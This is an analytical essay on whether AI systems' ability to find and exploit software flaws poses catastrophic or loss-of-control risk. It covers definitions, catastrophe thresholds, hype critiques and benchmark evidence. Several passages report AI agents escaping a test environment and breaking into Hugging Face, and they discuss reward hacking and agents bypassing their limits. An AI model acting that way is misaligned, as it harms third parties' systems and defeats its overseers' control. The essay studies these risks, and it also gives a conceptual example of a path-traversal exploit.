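# Is AI exploitation of software vulnerabilities a catastrophic risk or an overstated fear?

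## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Most software contains mistakes, and a few of them let a stranger take control of someone else's computer. Finding these flaws and turning them into working attacks used to be slow work for skilled people, but AI systems now do a good part of it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) reports that the company's model Astra can, given the right tools and access, find previously unknown flaws and develop attacks on them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This is OpenAI's assessment of its own product. AI researchers and network defenders disagree about how dangerous this capability is.

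The disagreement sharpened on 12 September, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026). He warned that a swarm, meaning a large group of AI systems working together, could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. Sabin (2026) collected security professionals' reactions in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*. Greg Notch of the security firm Expel called the idea "far-fetched". Numa Dhamani of iVerify, another security firm, thought taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive. But Rahul Madduluri of Doppel said swarms could already do many billions of dollars in damage by compromising a few widely used software providers.

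Madduluri and Dhamani could both be right, because causing billions of dollars in damage is different from controlling the internet. Dhamani said it is more useful to ask what "take over" means in practice. Much of the disagreement depends on terms like this, and several of them have exact meanings that are easier to understand through a single case.

### A flaw in a video recorder

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not permit. Suppose a company sells a recorder for shop security cameras that lets the owner fetch recordings from home. The owner's browser sends the recorder a file name, such as monday.mp4, and the recorder sends back that file from its folder of recordings. The vulnerability is that the programmer forgot to make the recorder check the name. On most computers, two dots and a slash mean "go up one folder", so a stranger who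 puts a few of those in front of a name can fetch any file on the machine, including the one that holds the administrator's password.

An exploit is a working input or program that takes advantage of a vulnerability. In this example, it might be a twenty-line program that sends the doctored name, picks the password out of the reply and logs in. Writing it would take an afternoon. Writing an exploit for better-defended software can be much harder, because the attacker has to get past further protections after the first flaw. Some flaws never yield a usable exploit, so the number of vulnerabilities an AI system has found doesn't measure how many ways there are to break in.

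The flaw is a zero-day until the recorder's maker fixes it, whether or not the maker knows about the missing check. Owners can do little about a zero-day except unplug the device, because they have no fix to install.

Suppose an honest researcher notices the problem and reports it to the maker. A programmer fixes it by adding three lines that reject any name containing dots and slashes in the wrong places. This change is called a patch. When the company releases it, the flaw also gets a CVE record, a numbered entry in the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. The catalogue leaves out flaws that a spy agency or a criminal keeps secret, and an entry is not evidence that anyone has used the flaw.

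The patch protects a recorder only once somebody installs it. Suppose the company has sold 400,000 recorders, and half of them still run the old software a month after the patch is released. The owners of those 200,000 recorders are in some ways worse off than before, because an attacker can now compare the old and new versions, see the three added lines and work out what they were for. Some of the recorders sit in back rooms and will run the old software until they break.

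An attacker who runs the exploit against all 200,000 and leaves a small program on each that can receive commands has built a botnet, a network of hijacked devices run by someone other than their owners. Real botnets are larger. DoNews' *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), a Chinese explainer on Amodei's warning, describes an operation against four botnets, which the US Justice Department announced with German and Canadian police in March 2026. The botnets had infected more than three million devices in total, mostly cameras, video recorders and routers, and their operators rented them out to other criminals. The article also describes Mirai, a botnet from about ten years ago whose early version broke into devices by trying 64 common combinations of user name and password. Mass hijacking therefore doesn't require AI, and it doesn't always require a clever exploit.

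AI could be used at nearly every step of this story. An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can take many steps towards a goal. The model writes a command, a surrounding program runs it and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. Such an agent could read the recorder's code, spot the missing check, write the exploit and try it on a test machine, and it could equally write the patch.

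Who can stop the agent depends on where its model runs. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can watch what customers do with it and cut them off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, the numbers that training produced, and run the model without the developer's supervision. Jacob Klein, who heads threat intelligence at Anthropic, told Axios that in a number of cases malicious users had moved to open models after running into the safeguards on Anthropic's own.

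### How much harm makes a catastrophe

Published definitions of "catastrophic" differ by a factor of hundreds. California's Senate Bill 53, a September 2025 law that requires large AI developers to publish how they manage the worst risks, sets a comparatively low bar. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one where an AI model could contribute materially to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or to property damage or loss above one billion dollars, in a single incident.

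People who cite the law often leave out the second half of its test, which requires the harm to come about in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it commits a cyberattack or certain serious crimes "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"; or it evades the control of its developer or user. A five-billion-dollar cyberattack in which a criminal directs the model throughout would thus seem to fall outside the definition, even though the legislators name AI-enabled hacking among their concerns in the preamble. The law also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

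OpenAI sets a far higher threshold. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company uses to decide which capabilities call for special precautions, defines "severe harm" as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. That sum is at least two hundred times California's figure, though the two measure slightly different things. If an attack stops hospitals and shops from working for a week, the lost business counts as economic damage, but much of it may not count as property damage, even under a law that includes intangible property. The 2023 version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, applied the term "catastrophic risk" to economic damage on a similar scale or severe harm to "many individuals", and expressly included threats to the existence of humanity.

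OpenAI also uses the low threshold in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. The framework sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage, and says that OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently. The same event could therefore count as catastrophic under one company document but not the other.

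According to Rai, in *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*, MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland used another threshold for catastrophe when they asked 272 experts about 24 risks. They defined a catastrophic outcome as something like a million deaths or losses above 100 billion dollars. The experts gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks a 12 per cent chance of such an outcome within five years, even with practical precautions. That figure combines weapons and hacking, so it is not an estimate for software exploitation alone.

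Human extinction is far more severe than any of these. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) notes that several hundred AI researchers have signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, though the statement does not mention loss of control.

A few hypothetical events show how much depends on the choice. In each, an AI agent powerful enough to fall under the California law acts without supervision.

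| Event | California's SB 53, in AGORA's copy | "Severe harm" as OpenAI defines it | Expert survey reported by Rai | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent ruins 10 million recorders worth $200 each; nobody is hurt | Yes ($2 billion) | No | No | No |
| The agent shuts down hospital computers and 60 patients die | Yes | No | No | No |
| The agent's botnet costs the world economy $150 billion | Yes, if over $1 billion of it is property | No | Yes | No |
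| The agent's botnet costs the world economy $300 billion | Yes, on the same condition | Yes | Yes | No |

Amodei's forecast of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage belongs in the bottom row. Such a disaster would be among the most expensive on record, but it would not put humanity in danger of extinction. A reader who takes "catastrophe" to mean extinction will misread his forecast and find it absurd. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake of treating evidence that AI could cause a two-billion-dollar incident as strong support for a warning about extinction.

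### Containment failure and loss of human control

The word "control" has caused at least as much confusion. A containment failure occurs when an AI agent acts outside the environment it was confined to, in a way people can still stop. For example, an agent being tested on a sealed set of computers might find a way out and start probing another company's server before the developer's staff notice and switch off the machines it runs on. The best-known case is the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

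Loss of human control is a much stronger condition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published in February, reserves the term for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". If a criminal runs an open-weight model that its developer cannot reach, the model is still under human control as long as the criminal can switch it off.

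The words "extremely costly" are new. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) instead used "no clear path to regaining control", which describes people who do not know what to do. The later phrase also covers people who know what to do but could hardly bear the consequences, for instance if they had to disconnect a country's networks for a week. Nobody has quantified "extremely costly", so there will be borderline cases.

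Other people use "loss of control" far more loosely. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as humans losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) counts any case where developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. The Hugging Face attack was a loss of control in that sense, but not in the sense used by Bengio and colleagues, because OpenAI's staff stopped it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out that in the widest sense even a chatbot that gets round one of its own guardrails qualifies. A headline that AI has "escaped control" may refer to any of these.

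Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a scale that sorts events by how severe they are and how hard they are to end, as *Signals in the Noise* and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence* both describe. A deviation is minor and easy to stop. A bounded loss of control causes severe damage that people can contain, but with difficulty. A strict loss of control is severe and permanent.

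The scale has no name for a fourth combination, an AI system that nobody can get rid of but that does little harm. An example would be a program that copied itself indefinitely among neglected video recorders and did nothing else. The 2024 interim report allows for this possibility when it says that an irreversible loss of control "is not necessarily catastrophic". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) makes the same point in a footnote, though it adds that most such outcomes would probably be bad. An argument that an AI system would be both impossible to stop and catastrophic therefore has to establish each claim separately.

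### Two arguments and five claims

The fear that AI exploitation of software could end in disaster rests on two arguments. The first, the misuse argument, is that people using AI to exploit software could cause a catastrophe. The second, the loss-of-control argument, is that AI systems able to exploit software could escape human control. The people who worry most treat these as separate risks. Amodei lists "the risk of losing control of AI systems" separately from the misuse of AI for cyberattacks in an essay quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. OpenAI plans separate safeguards against malicious users and against a misaligned model, meaning one whose goals conflict with what people intend.

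Between them the arguments rely on five claims.

- Capability: AI systems can find vulnerabilities in real, well-defended software and turn them into working exploits. Both arguments need this, though not to the same degree. A criminal can step in where the model gets stuck, while an agent outside human control has no such helper and must manage every step.
- Attackers' advantage: AI helps people who break into systems more than it helps people who repair them, and for long enough to matter. This does not follow from capability, because the maker of the recorder can run the same agent on its own code before it sells a single machine.
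- Scale of damage: the break-ins add up to harm above a stated threshold. Most hacked devices are a nuisance, and the road from many nuisances to 50 deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars needs describing.
- Action without instruction: AI agents take unauthorised actions, which are actions on systems that nobody told or allowed them to touch.
- Persistence: the agents keep running while people try to shut them down. An ordinary botnet gets by on tiny programs, but an AI model needs serious computing power, and Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training body, told Sabin that this gives defenders a "leash" they never had before.

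The misuse argument depends on claims about capability, attackers' advantage and scale of damage. It doesn't require an AI system that disobeys, because a criminal can make good use of an obedient one. The loss-of-control argument depends on claims about capability, action without instruction and persistence. For the result to be catastrophic, the claim about damage must also hold in a particular form, in which the harm lasts because nobody can remove its source.

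The misuse argument needs every link to hold, so being sure of one settles less than it appears to. In a made-up example, a person is 90 per cent sure of capability, gives attackers' advantage a 50 per cent chance if capability holds, and gives catastrophic damage a 30 per cent chance if both hold. That person should put the misuse argument at about 14 per cent (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3). If a new model removed all doubt about capability and the other two estimates stayed the same, the figure would rise only to 15 per cent. Two people can therefore read the same impressive test result and still disagree widely about the risk, because they differ on the other links.

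So a person can accept one argument without accepting the other. A hospital's head of security may expect criminals with AI to kill patients, but also believe that any agent that strays from its instructions will stop when somebody shuts it down. The reverse position is less common but coherent. Someone may think that defenders with AI will patch software faster than criminals can attack it, but still fear a model that would have to defeat only the few systems that confine and monitor it. OpenAI describes this danger in its framework, where it says that a model able to act for long periods without direction and get around the company's restrictions and monitoring could leave the company unable to track all the other risks.

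Bengio and colleagues also treat loss of control as requiring both the capabilities that would make it possible and a propensity to use them that way. In February 2026 they judged that current systems showed early signs of such capabilities, but not at the level required. OpenAI's announcement about Astra, some seven months later, bears on capability but not on whether a model would use that skill unasked.

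Some scenarios combine elements of both arguments. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* that his big worry is an industrial disaster caused by an out-of-control AI, and that a disaster need not involve the whole internet. In his scenario, the agent acts without instruction and does serious damage, but it does not have to persist. Even if it stopped as soon as someone intervened, the plant would already have burned down. An agent can also persist without disobeying anyone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists deliberate human decisions to release highly autonomous systems among the routes to loss of control. A criminal who releases a self-copying agent and then cannot call it back has misused AI and lost control of it, even if the agent does only what the criminal told it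 to do.

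## Why warnings that machines could escape human control were dismissed as hype

In a 1951 speech, the British mathematician Alan Turing suggested that intelligent machines could one day take control of society. He reasoned, as CBS News recalls, that once machines began to think they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". Turing also referred to *Erewhon*, a satirical novel by Samuel Butler, so people who complain that the idea comes from fiction have a point about its origins. For decades the warning had few practical consequences because no machine came close to fulfilling it.

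### The model that OpenAI held back

The argument over AI companies' own warnings began in its present form on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2. The model could write several coherent paragraphs on many subjects, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The company released a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the data and the training code. It feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. The warning was about people misusing generated text, and OpenAI did not claim that GPT-2 might break into computers or act on its own.

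Critics accused OpenAI of seeking hype. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), by a former OpenAI intern, weighed that accusation the following month. The writer was nonetheless shocked by how good GPT-2 was, having spent part of 2016 searching an earlier dialogue system's output for a single plausible sentence. EFF, a digital-rights group, thought OpenAI could have handled the release much better, whether or not it was right to withhold the model, and saw risks in hinting at dangers without backing them up.

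OpenAI called its decision an experiment, admitted that it wasn't sure it was right, and said that some researchers could already reproduce the model. Over the following months it released larger versions in stages, so that people could study each before the next came out. According to MIT Technology Review, the February version was 8 per cent of the full size and a later one about a quarter. Some outsiders took similar precautions. OpenAI's August 2019 progress report, *GPT-2*, records that Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents would attack seven years later, decided not to release the large GPT-2 model. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute also held back the large versions of GROVER, their own similar model.

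OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model that November. Its release notice, *GPT-2*, reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but added that the company could not know of every threat and that misuse would become more likely as the output became more reliable and coherent.

### The letters of 2023

Governments began to discuss loss of control four years later. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a halt to AI development in an open letter and asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* cites critics who accused the signatories of putting imagined apocalypses ahead of present problems such as racist and sexist bias. The statement on extinction risk followed in May, and its signatories included the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic.

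By the end of the year the subject had reached the US Senate. In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, the linguist Bender and the sociologist Hanna describe a forum at which Senator Chuck Schumer asked his guests for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to AI destroying humanity. The answers ranged from 0 to 90 per cent. Bender and Hanna think he should never have asked the question in that form. They and other critics combine several arguments that need separate answers.

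### The profit in seeming powerful

Bode argues in *Selling You The End Of The World* that AI executives want their software to look more capable than it is, especially before they sell shares to the public, and that they want to scare lawmakers into passing rules that the companies get to write. Bender and Hanna add that frightening talk makes the people who build the technology look powerful, even godlike. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* reports that after Anthropic described a large AI-driven cyberattack, Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, accused such companies of using questionable studies to win rules that would disadvantage open models. LeCun still worked for Meta, which published its own open models, so his employer also had something at stake.

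An obvious reply is that frightening customers is an odd way to sell to them. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport imagines Ford publishing a glossy report warning that its F-150 trucks might burst into flames, and that Ford can do nothing about it while less cautious carmakers exist. Newport means this as a rebuke to the AI companies, but their defenders can argue that since no carmaker would advertise like this, the warnings are probably sincere.

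The critics answer that danger helps sell AI, though it doesn't help sell trucks. Olson (2026), in *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch", and Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) suggests that alarming stories about a model may be better advertising than a company could buy. This is plausible, because catching fire is a defect in a truck, while a model that can break into computers sounds like a very good programmer, which may attract investors.

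In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) observes that nuclear power companies always played down the chance or size of a catastrophe. He takes the contrast as a sign that AI companies have invented a new trick. But it is also evidence that companies with a real catastrophic risk usually find it more profitable to keep quiet, which makes AI companies' warnings harder to explain by profit alone.

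The critics also disagree about what the fear is meant to achieve. LeCun thinks it leads to regulation that hurts competitors. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published an argument that executives' talk of danger helps keep regulators away. Bode's view could reconcile the two, since companies might want weak rules that they write themselves. But if strict rules, weak rules and no rules all fit the theory, none of them can count as evidence for it.

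The companies' conduct adds to the suspicion. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that when an AI company describes its future models as dangerous, people naturally ask why it is racing to build them. Kayser-Bril points out that the executives who called for a pause in March 2023 did not pause. Anthropic answers, in a post that Bode quotes, that slowing down could leave everyone less safe if it only lets the least cautious developers catch up. That answer is convenient for Anthropic, but a company could sincerely believe it, and even hypocrisy would not make the warning false.

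Proof that Amodei believes his warning would clear him of dishonesty, but it would not show that he is right. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Mythos Preview from general release because of its capabilities. LeCun dismissed the drama as "BS from self-delusion", according to NewsX's *Mythos drama Meta AI chief scientist Yann LeCun comments on Mythos AI*. He was accusing people of fooling themselves rather than lying. Bode likewise suspects that some engineers have read too much science fiction and frightened themselves.

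To see how much a motive should matter, suppose that a company with nothing to gain announces a dangerous capability in 90 per cent of cases where it has one and in 5 per cent of cases where it doesn't. Its announcement is 18 times more likely if the capability is real, so a listener who started at even odds should now be about 95 per cent sure. A company that profits from the claim might make it in 90 per cent of cases where it has the capability and in 60 per cent of cases where it doesn't. The same listener should then be only 60 per cent sure. The profit motive makes the announcement much weaker evidence, but the listener should still think the capability more likely than before.

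Now suppose an independent team examines the model and confirms the claim, which it would do 80 per cent of the time if the claim were true and 10 per cent of the time if it were false. The listener's confidence in the claim should rise from 60 per cent to about 92 per cent, and the company's motive no longer matters much.

Some social media users called the Hugging Face attack a marketing stunt. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls this ridiculous, because law enforcement got involved and OpenAI took days to notice that its models had hacked a partner. The columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, concedes that OpenAI might benefit from presenting a serious security failure as proof of its models' skill, but he doubts that the benefit outweighs the risk.

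Better evidence comes from people outside OpenAI. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had found and contained an AI agent in its systems, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. A company has little to gain from publicizing its own break-in. OpenAI then gave access to two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI research groups. They worked on the case over six days and published a 91-page report, according to Platformer. No law required OpenAI to disclose that much, so outsiders depended on the company's cooperation for part of the evidence.

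Confirming that an attack happened does not show how impressive it was. *The first known runaway AI agent* (Willison, 2026) links to a commentary by Martin Alderson, who points out that Hugging Face runs untrusted models and code through many interfaces. That gives an attacker more openings than most companies do.

### Attention taken from present harms

Bender and Hanna also call p(doom) "a ruse" that distracts people from the harm that automated systems do now. They give the example of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his two young daughters in January 2020 because a facial recognition search had matched his driving licence photo to footage of a theft by someone else. Another example is teenagers using apps to make fake nude images of their classmates. In a passage that Eye quotes, Bender and Hanna add that people who care about humanity's future should be building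 support for cutting carbon emissions, whereas the AI industry keeps building models that need more energy.

Kayser-Bril says that US government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 discussed the risks of AI without mentioning the collapse of society. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the extinction statement and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Some months later she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. The order of events fits his theory, but he has no document showing that an executive planned the diversion, and von der Leyen may have had other reasons.

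Even if he is right about the politics, the complaint is about priorities. A government could put far too little effort into preventing wrongful arrests and far too much into preventing machine takeover, and takeover could still be possible. Software exploitation is also hard to classify as either a present or an imagined harm. CBS News treats the Hugging Face attack as one of the immediate threats that talk of takeover obscures, while Platformer's columnist sees it as a sign that models may one day copy themselves elsewhere on the internet.

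A related complaint is that talk of runaway machines lets people escape blame. Qubit's *Félelem vagy elszámoltatás*, a Hungarian article from October 2026, argues that such talk hides human decisions about how to train a model, what permissions to give it and where to let it run. Bode wants companies prosecuted when badly designed software does damage. They are right that a company remains responsible for its agents. Platformer's columnist argues that this responsibility is compatible with the warning, since OpenAI left its models unattended for days and the models broke into another company. The negligence gave the agents the opportunity, and the next negligent company may be running more capable agents.

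### Alarms that came to nothing

People had some reason to discount new warnings because they had heard several before and seen no disaster. Machines have not taken over in the 75 years since Turing's warning, and OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone had misused GPT-2. Olson noted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke of existential risk in 2023 but that he and his peers had lately been warning about jobs instead. In April 2026, five months before Amodei's warning about the internet, she called the older kind of doom-mongering passé.

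How much to discount warnings that machines could escape human control depends on what the earlier alarms were about. OpenAI warned in 2019 that people might misuse generated text. If that warning was mistaken, it is weak evidence about whether an agent can exploit software, and no evidence about whether an agent would keep running while people tried to stop it. It is stronger evidence about how well a company can judge the danger of a model that few outsiders have used.

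The GPT-2 record is hard to judge even on that narrower point. OpenAI withheld the full model for most of the period in which it looked for misuse, and an effective precaution can look the same as an unnecessary one. Turing's warning is even harder to judge, because the remark people quote describes what would happen once machines began to think but gives no date for when that would be.

### What a language model is supposed to lack

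New Lines Magazine wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT finds patterns in existing text and recombines them, and is no more conscious than a phone's autocorrect. After the Hugging Face attack, a critic told Platformer's columnist that the only intent came from the prompt. A commentary at VUB, a university in Brussels, objected that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel anthropomorphised the agents by describing them as three successive "AI civilisations".

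The objection is strongest when it explains the behaviour as well as denying the intent. Qubit attributes what looks like a model's own will to reward hacking, in which the model finds a loophole that earns a high score without doing what its makers wanted. If an agent is told to get some information and the shortest route goes through a fence, it will take that route because nobody told it not to.

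This account explains well how an agent might misbehave, but it isn't very reassuring, because the loss-of-control argument doesn't require agents to be conscious or to resent their confinement. GPT-2 could only produce text for someone to read, but an agent can run commands, and a command to copy a password file has the same effect whether or not the agent intended it. Bypassing the limits set on an agent is likewise an unauthorised action, regardless of intent.

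Another of the columnist's correspondents said that the model had merely learned from hacker stories and science fiction. That may explain the behaviour, but the harm to the owner of the hacked server is the same. If models do learn to behave like the rogue machines in stories, the correspondent's explanation is itself a reason for concern.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a more substantial case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They accept that AI could matter as much as electricity, but they expect its effects to spread over decades and regard it as a tool that people can keep under control. Their view does not depend on models remaining weak, so an impressive test result alone cannot refute it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to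 be true. Arguing from motive is no better when directed at the sceptics, because a comforting view can still be correct.

### Whether anyone can test the claim

CBS News describes fears of an AI takeover as not necessarily wrong but "for now unknowable". Bender and Hanna are harsher and say that estimates of p(doom) come from fantasy, not data. The Senate forum partly supports them. Informed people there gave answers ranging from 0 to 90 per cent to the same question, so they were plainly not deriving them from a shared body of evidence. That is a good reason to distrust all the numbers, including the estimate of zero.

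Nobody can safely test whether AI systems would permanently escape human control, but people can test the steps that would lead there. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, describes patterns that would be worrying and collects documented cases of them, starting with the case of OpenAI's models inside Hugging Face. It also defines warning levels that run from normal operation to a fundamental compromise of control. A scale like this is informative only if reassuring evidence can lower the warning level. People who use one should say in advance what evidence would lower it, such as a year in which agents with more skill and more freedom made fewer attempts to leave their test environments.

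### How to tell a sound claim from a hyped one

Anyone who claims that an AI can hack systems should name the targets. "Our model can break into critical systems" could refer to a fully patched web browser or to a neglected video recorder. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that Anthropic had used "purposely vague language" in its Mythos announcement and had not substantiated the model's capacities, according to remarks from the Guardian reproduced in the newsletter BagheeraAltered. Companies have a reason to withhold some details, because describing a zero-day before a patch exists helps attackers. But they can still publish a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the full description, when they make the claim. Once the patch is out, they can publish the description, and anyone can check that it matches the hash.

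The claim should also include the number of attempts. A model that succeeds in ten of 12 attempted break-ins is very different from one that succeeds in ten of 10,000. OpenAI did fairly well on this in 2019, when it said that GPT-2 produced reasonable samples about half the time on familiar subjects and could do poorly on technical ones. It also disclosed in a footnote that its staff had chosen the published samples by hand. It did worse with GPT-4. According to Quanta Magazine, the system card, a document in which a company describes a model's training and failures, included an alarming story about GPT-4 but left out the prompts and interventions of the people involved. A count of successes means little if the reader doesn't know how much help the model had. The dispute over the figures for Mythos Preview also stems from missing context of this kind.

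Only outsiders who have tested a model can independently confirm a company's claims about it. Yoshua Bengio responded to Mythos by calling for urgent international cooperation, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation*. He doesn't work for Anthropic, which weakens the suspicion of salesmanship, but his opinion is weaker evidence than an independent test would be. Such a test will often be unavailable at first because, as Axios points out, the companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them. A claim made during that period may be true and important, but it deserves only provisional belief until someone outside the company can try the model.

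Finally, the claim should include a prediction that could fail. A reader commenting on Schneier's security blog post *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) saw no flood of patches for critical flaws and concluded that there was no evidence for Mythos' abilities. The comment appeared ten days after Anthropic's announcement, which was far too soon to tell, but the test was sensible. If a model has found many serious flaws in widely used software, patches and CVE records should follow within months, and Anthropic could predict roughly how many and by when.

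LeCun's remark about self-delusion contains no such prediction. Amodei's forecast at least has a deadline, since the 12 months he allowed end in September 2027. But he said only that a swarm could take over the internet, so a year without a major attack would not prove him wrong, and people could disagree about whether a large attack had proved him right. He could fix much of this by saying what share of the world's routers a swarm would have to control, and for how long.

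## How well AI systems find and exploit flaws in real software

In April 2024, Richard Fang, Rohan Bindu, Akul Gupta and Daniel Kang of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign gave GPT-4 a set of tools and tested it on 15 vulnerabilities that were already public. The model exploited 13 of them (87 per cent) when it had the CVE record's description of each flaw, but only one (7 per cent) without the descriptions.

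Today's AI agents regularly find flaws that nobody has described to them. The disagreement is now about how often their findings are correct, how many flaws they miss, and whether they could break into an actively defended network.

### From a guess to a proof

Suppose an agent has the code of the video recorder described earlier and a test machine to run it on. It reads the code to see what the recorder accepts from strangers, and finds a part that receives a file name and sends back the file without checking the name. The agent guesses that a doctored name would bring back a file from outside the recordings folder, so it starts a copy of the recorder and sends one. If it gets an error, either the guess was wrong or it built the name badly, so it reads the error and tries again. Once the recorder returns the password file, the agent has proved that the flaw is real.

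In larger programs, an AI agent often proves that a flaw exists by causing a crash. A browser may mishandle its memory only after a particular series of operations, so the agent has to work out which input produces that series. It tests inputs on a special build of the browser that reports memory errors as they happen.

*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "proof of vulnerability" for an input or procedure that shows a flaw is real. Such proof matters because a language model can write a persuasive report about a flaw that doesn't exist, and somebody then has to spend an hour checking it. In 2025, only about 5 per cent of the reports sent to curl, a widely used program for transferring data, were valid. At wolfSSL, an encryption library, the share has reached 97 per cent, and by October 2026 curl's maintainer was describing a high volume of good reports. Better models probably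 explain part of the improvement. A proof also lets the maintainer run a file, which is much quicker than checking an argument.

Careful testers rerun an agent's proof themselves rather than rely on its claim that the proof worked. In *SEC-bench Pro*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 344 past flaws in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and in the parts of Chrome and Firefox that run websites' code. They try each proof on the vulnerable, patched and latest versions of the software. If a proof crashes the vulnerable version but not the patched one, it has probably hit the right flaw.

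That rule sometimes rejects a correct answer. An agent may reach the same flaw by a second route that the patch failed to close, so the patched version crashes too. The researchers therefore have another language model assess the evidence from all three versions. When they compared its verdicts with the correct ones, 99.1 per cent of the proofs it accepted were good, and it accepted 97.2 per cent of the good ones.

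GPT-5.5, working through OpenAI's coding agent Codex, produced valid proofs for 58 per cent of the 344 flaws. All of the flaws were public, so the model may have seen some in training. Memory can't explain every result, though, because the project also found two zero-days in Chrome's engine. Google paid a $20,000 bounty for a flaw the project found that let code escape one of the browser's protective barriers.

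Crashing a program does not amount to controlling it, and other tests cover that later stage. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes one, ExploitBench, in which the model receives a vulnerability and has to develop a complete exploit. British and American government testers used it on the open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026.

### Levels of autonomy

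A claim that "AI found a flaw" could mean that a model confirmed an engineer's hunch, or that it worked alone for a week. Lbath and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Université Grenoble Alpes and the University of Maryland tried to sort out such claims in November 2026. They used a method from the car industry, which grades self-driving cars by how much of the driving is left to the human.

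Their scale has six levels of autonomy, from A0 to A5. A second scale grades how often the results are correct. At C0 most results are wrong, and the level doesn't count. At C1 most are right, but each still needs checking. At C2 they are right as often as an expert's, or about nine times in ten where nobody has published a rate for experts. At C3 they are as accurate as an expert's on code that specialists and automated tools had already examined for years. The table gives the month when any system first reached each combination for finding flaws in real software.

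| Level | What the system does | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Nothing | – | – | – |
| A1 | Advises a human, who takes every action | – | – | – |
| A2 | Carries out steps that a human specifies | January 2024 | February 2025 | – |
| A3 | Plans and runs the whole task, but a human sets up each target or helps when it gets stuck | October 2024 | May 2025 | May 2026 |
| A4 | Completes the task on a given target with no human help | June 2025 | August 2025 | May 2026 |
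| A5 | Chooses its own targets, works for long periods and recovers from its own failures | July 2026 | – | – |

In 2024, models mostly filled in steps of a process that people had designed. About a year and a half later, they could carry out the whole process on a target someone gave them. They reached A4 for confirming suspected flaws in the same months as for finding them. They did not write patches without help until October 2025 at C1 and September 2026 at C2, when OpenAI reported that it had to withdraw only 0.53 per cent of the fixes from one of its patching systems.

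Some of these dates have stronger evidence behind them than others. The June 2025 entry is based on reports that the security company XBOW sent from its agent to companies that pay for them. The recipients judged 72 per cent of 886 reports to be genuine, but XBOW's staff had reviewed the reports before sending them. Without that case, A4 begins in August 2025, when an agent for Android apps confirmed 97 per cent of the zero-days it reported. The C3 entry at A4 is for Claude Mythos Preview. The only entry at A5, the highest level, comes from an accident rather than a test. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face and other companies.

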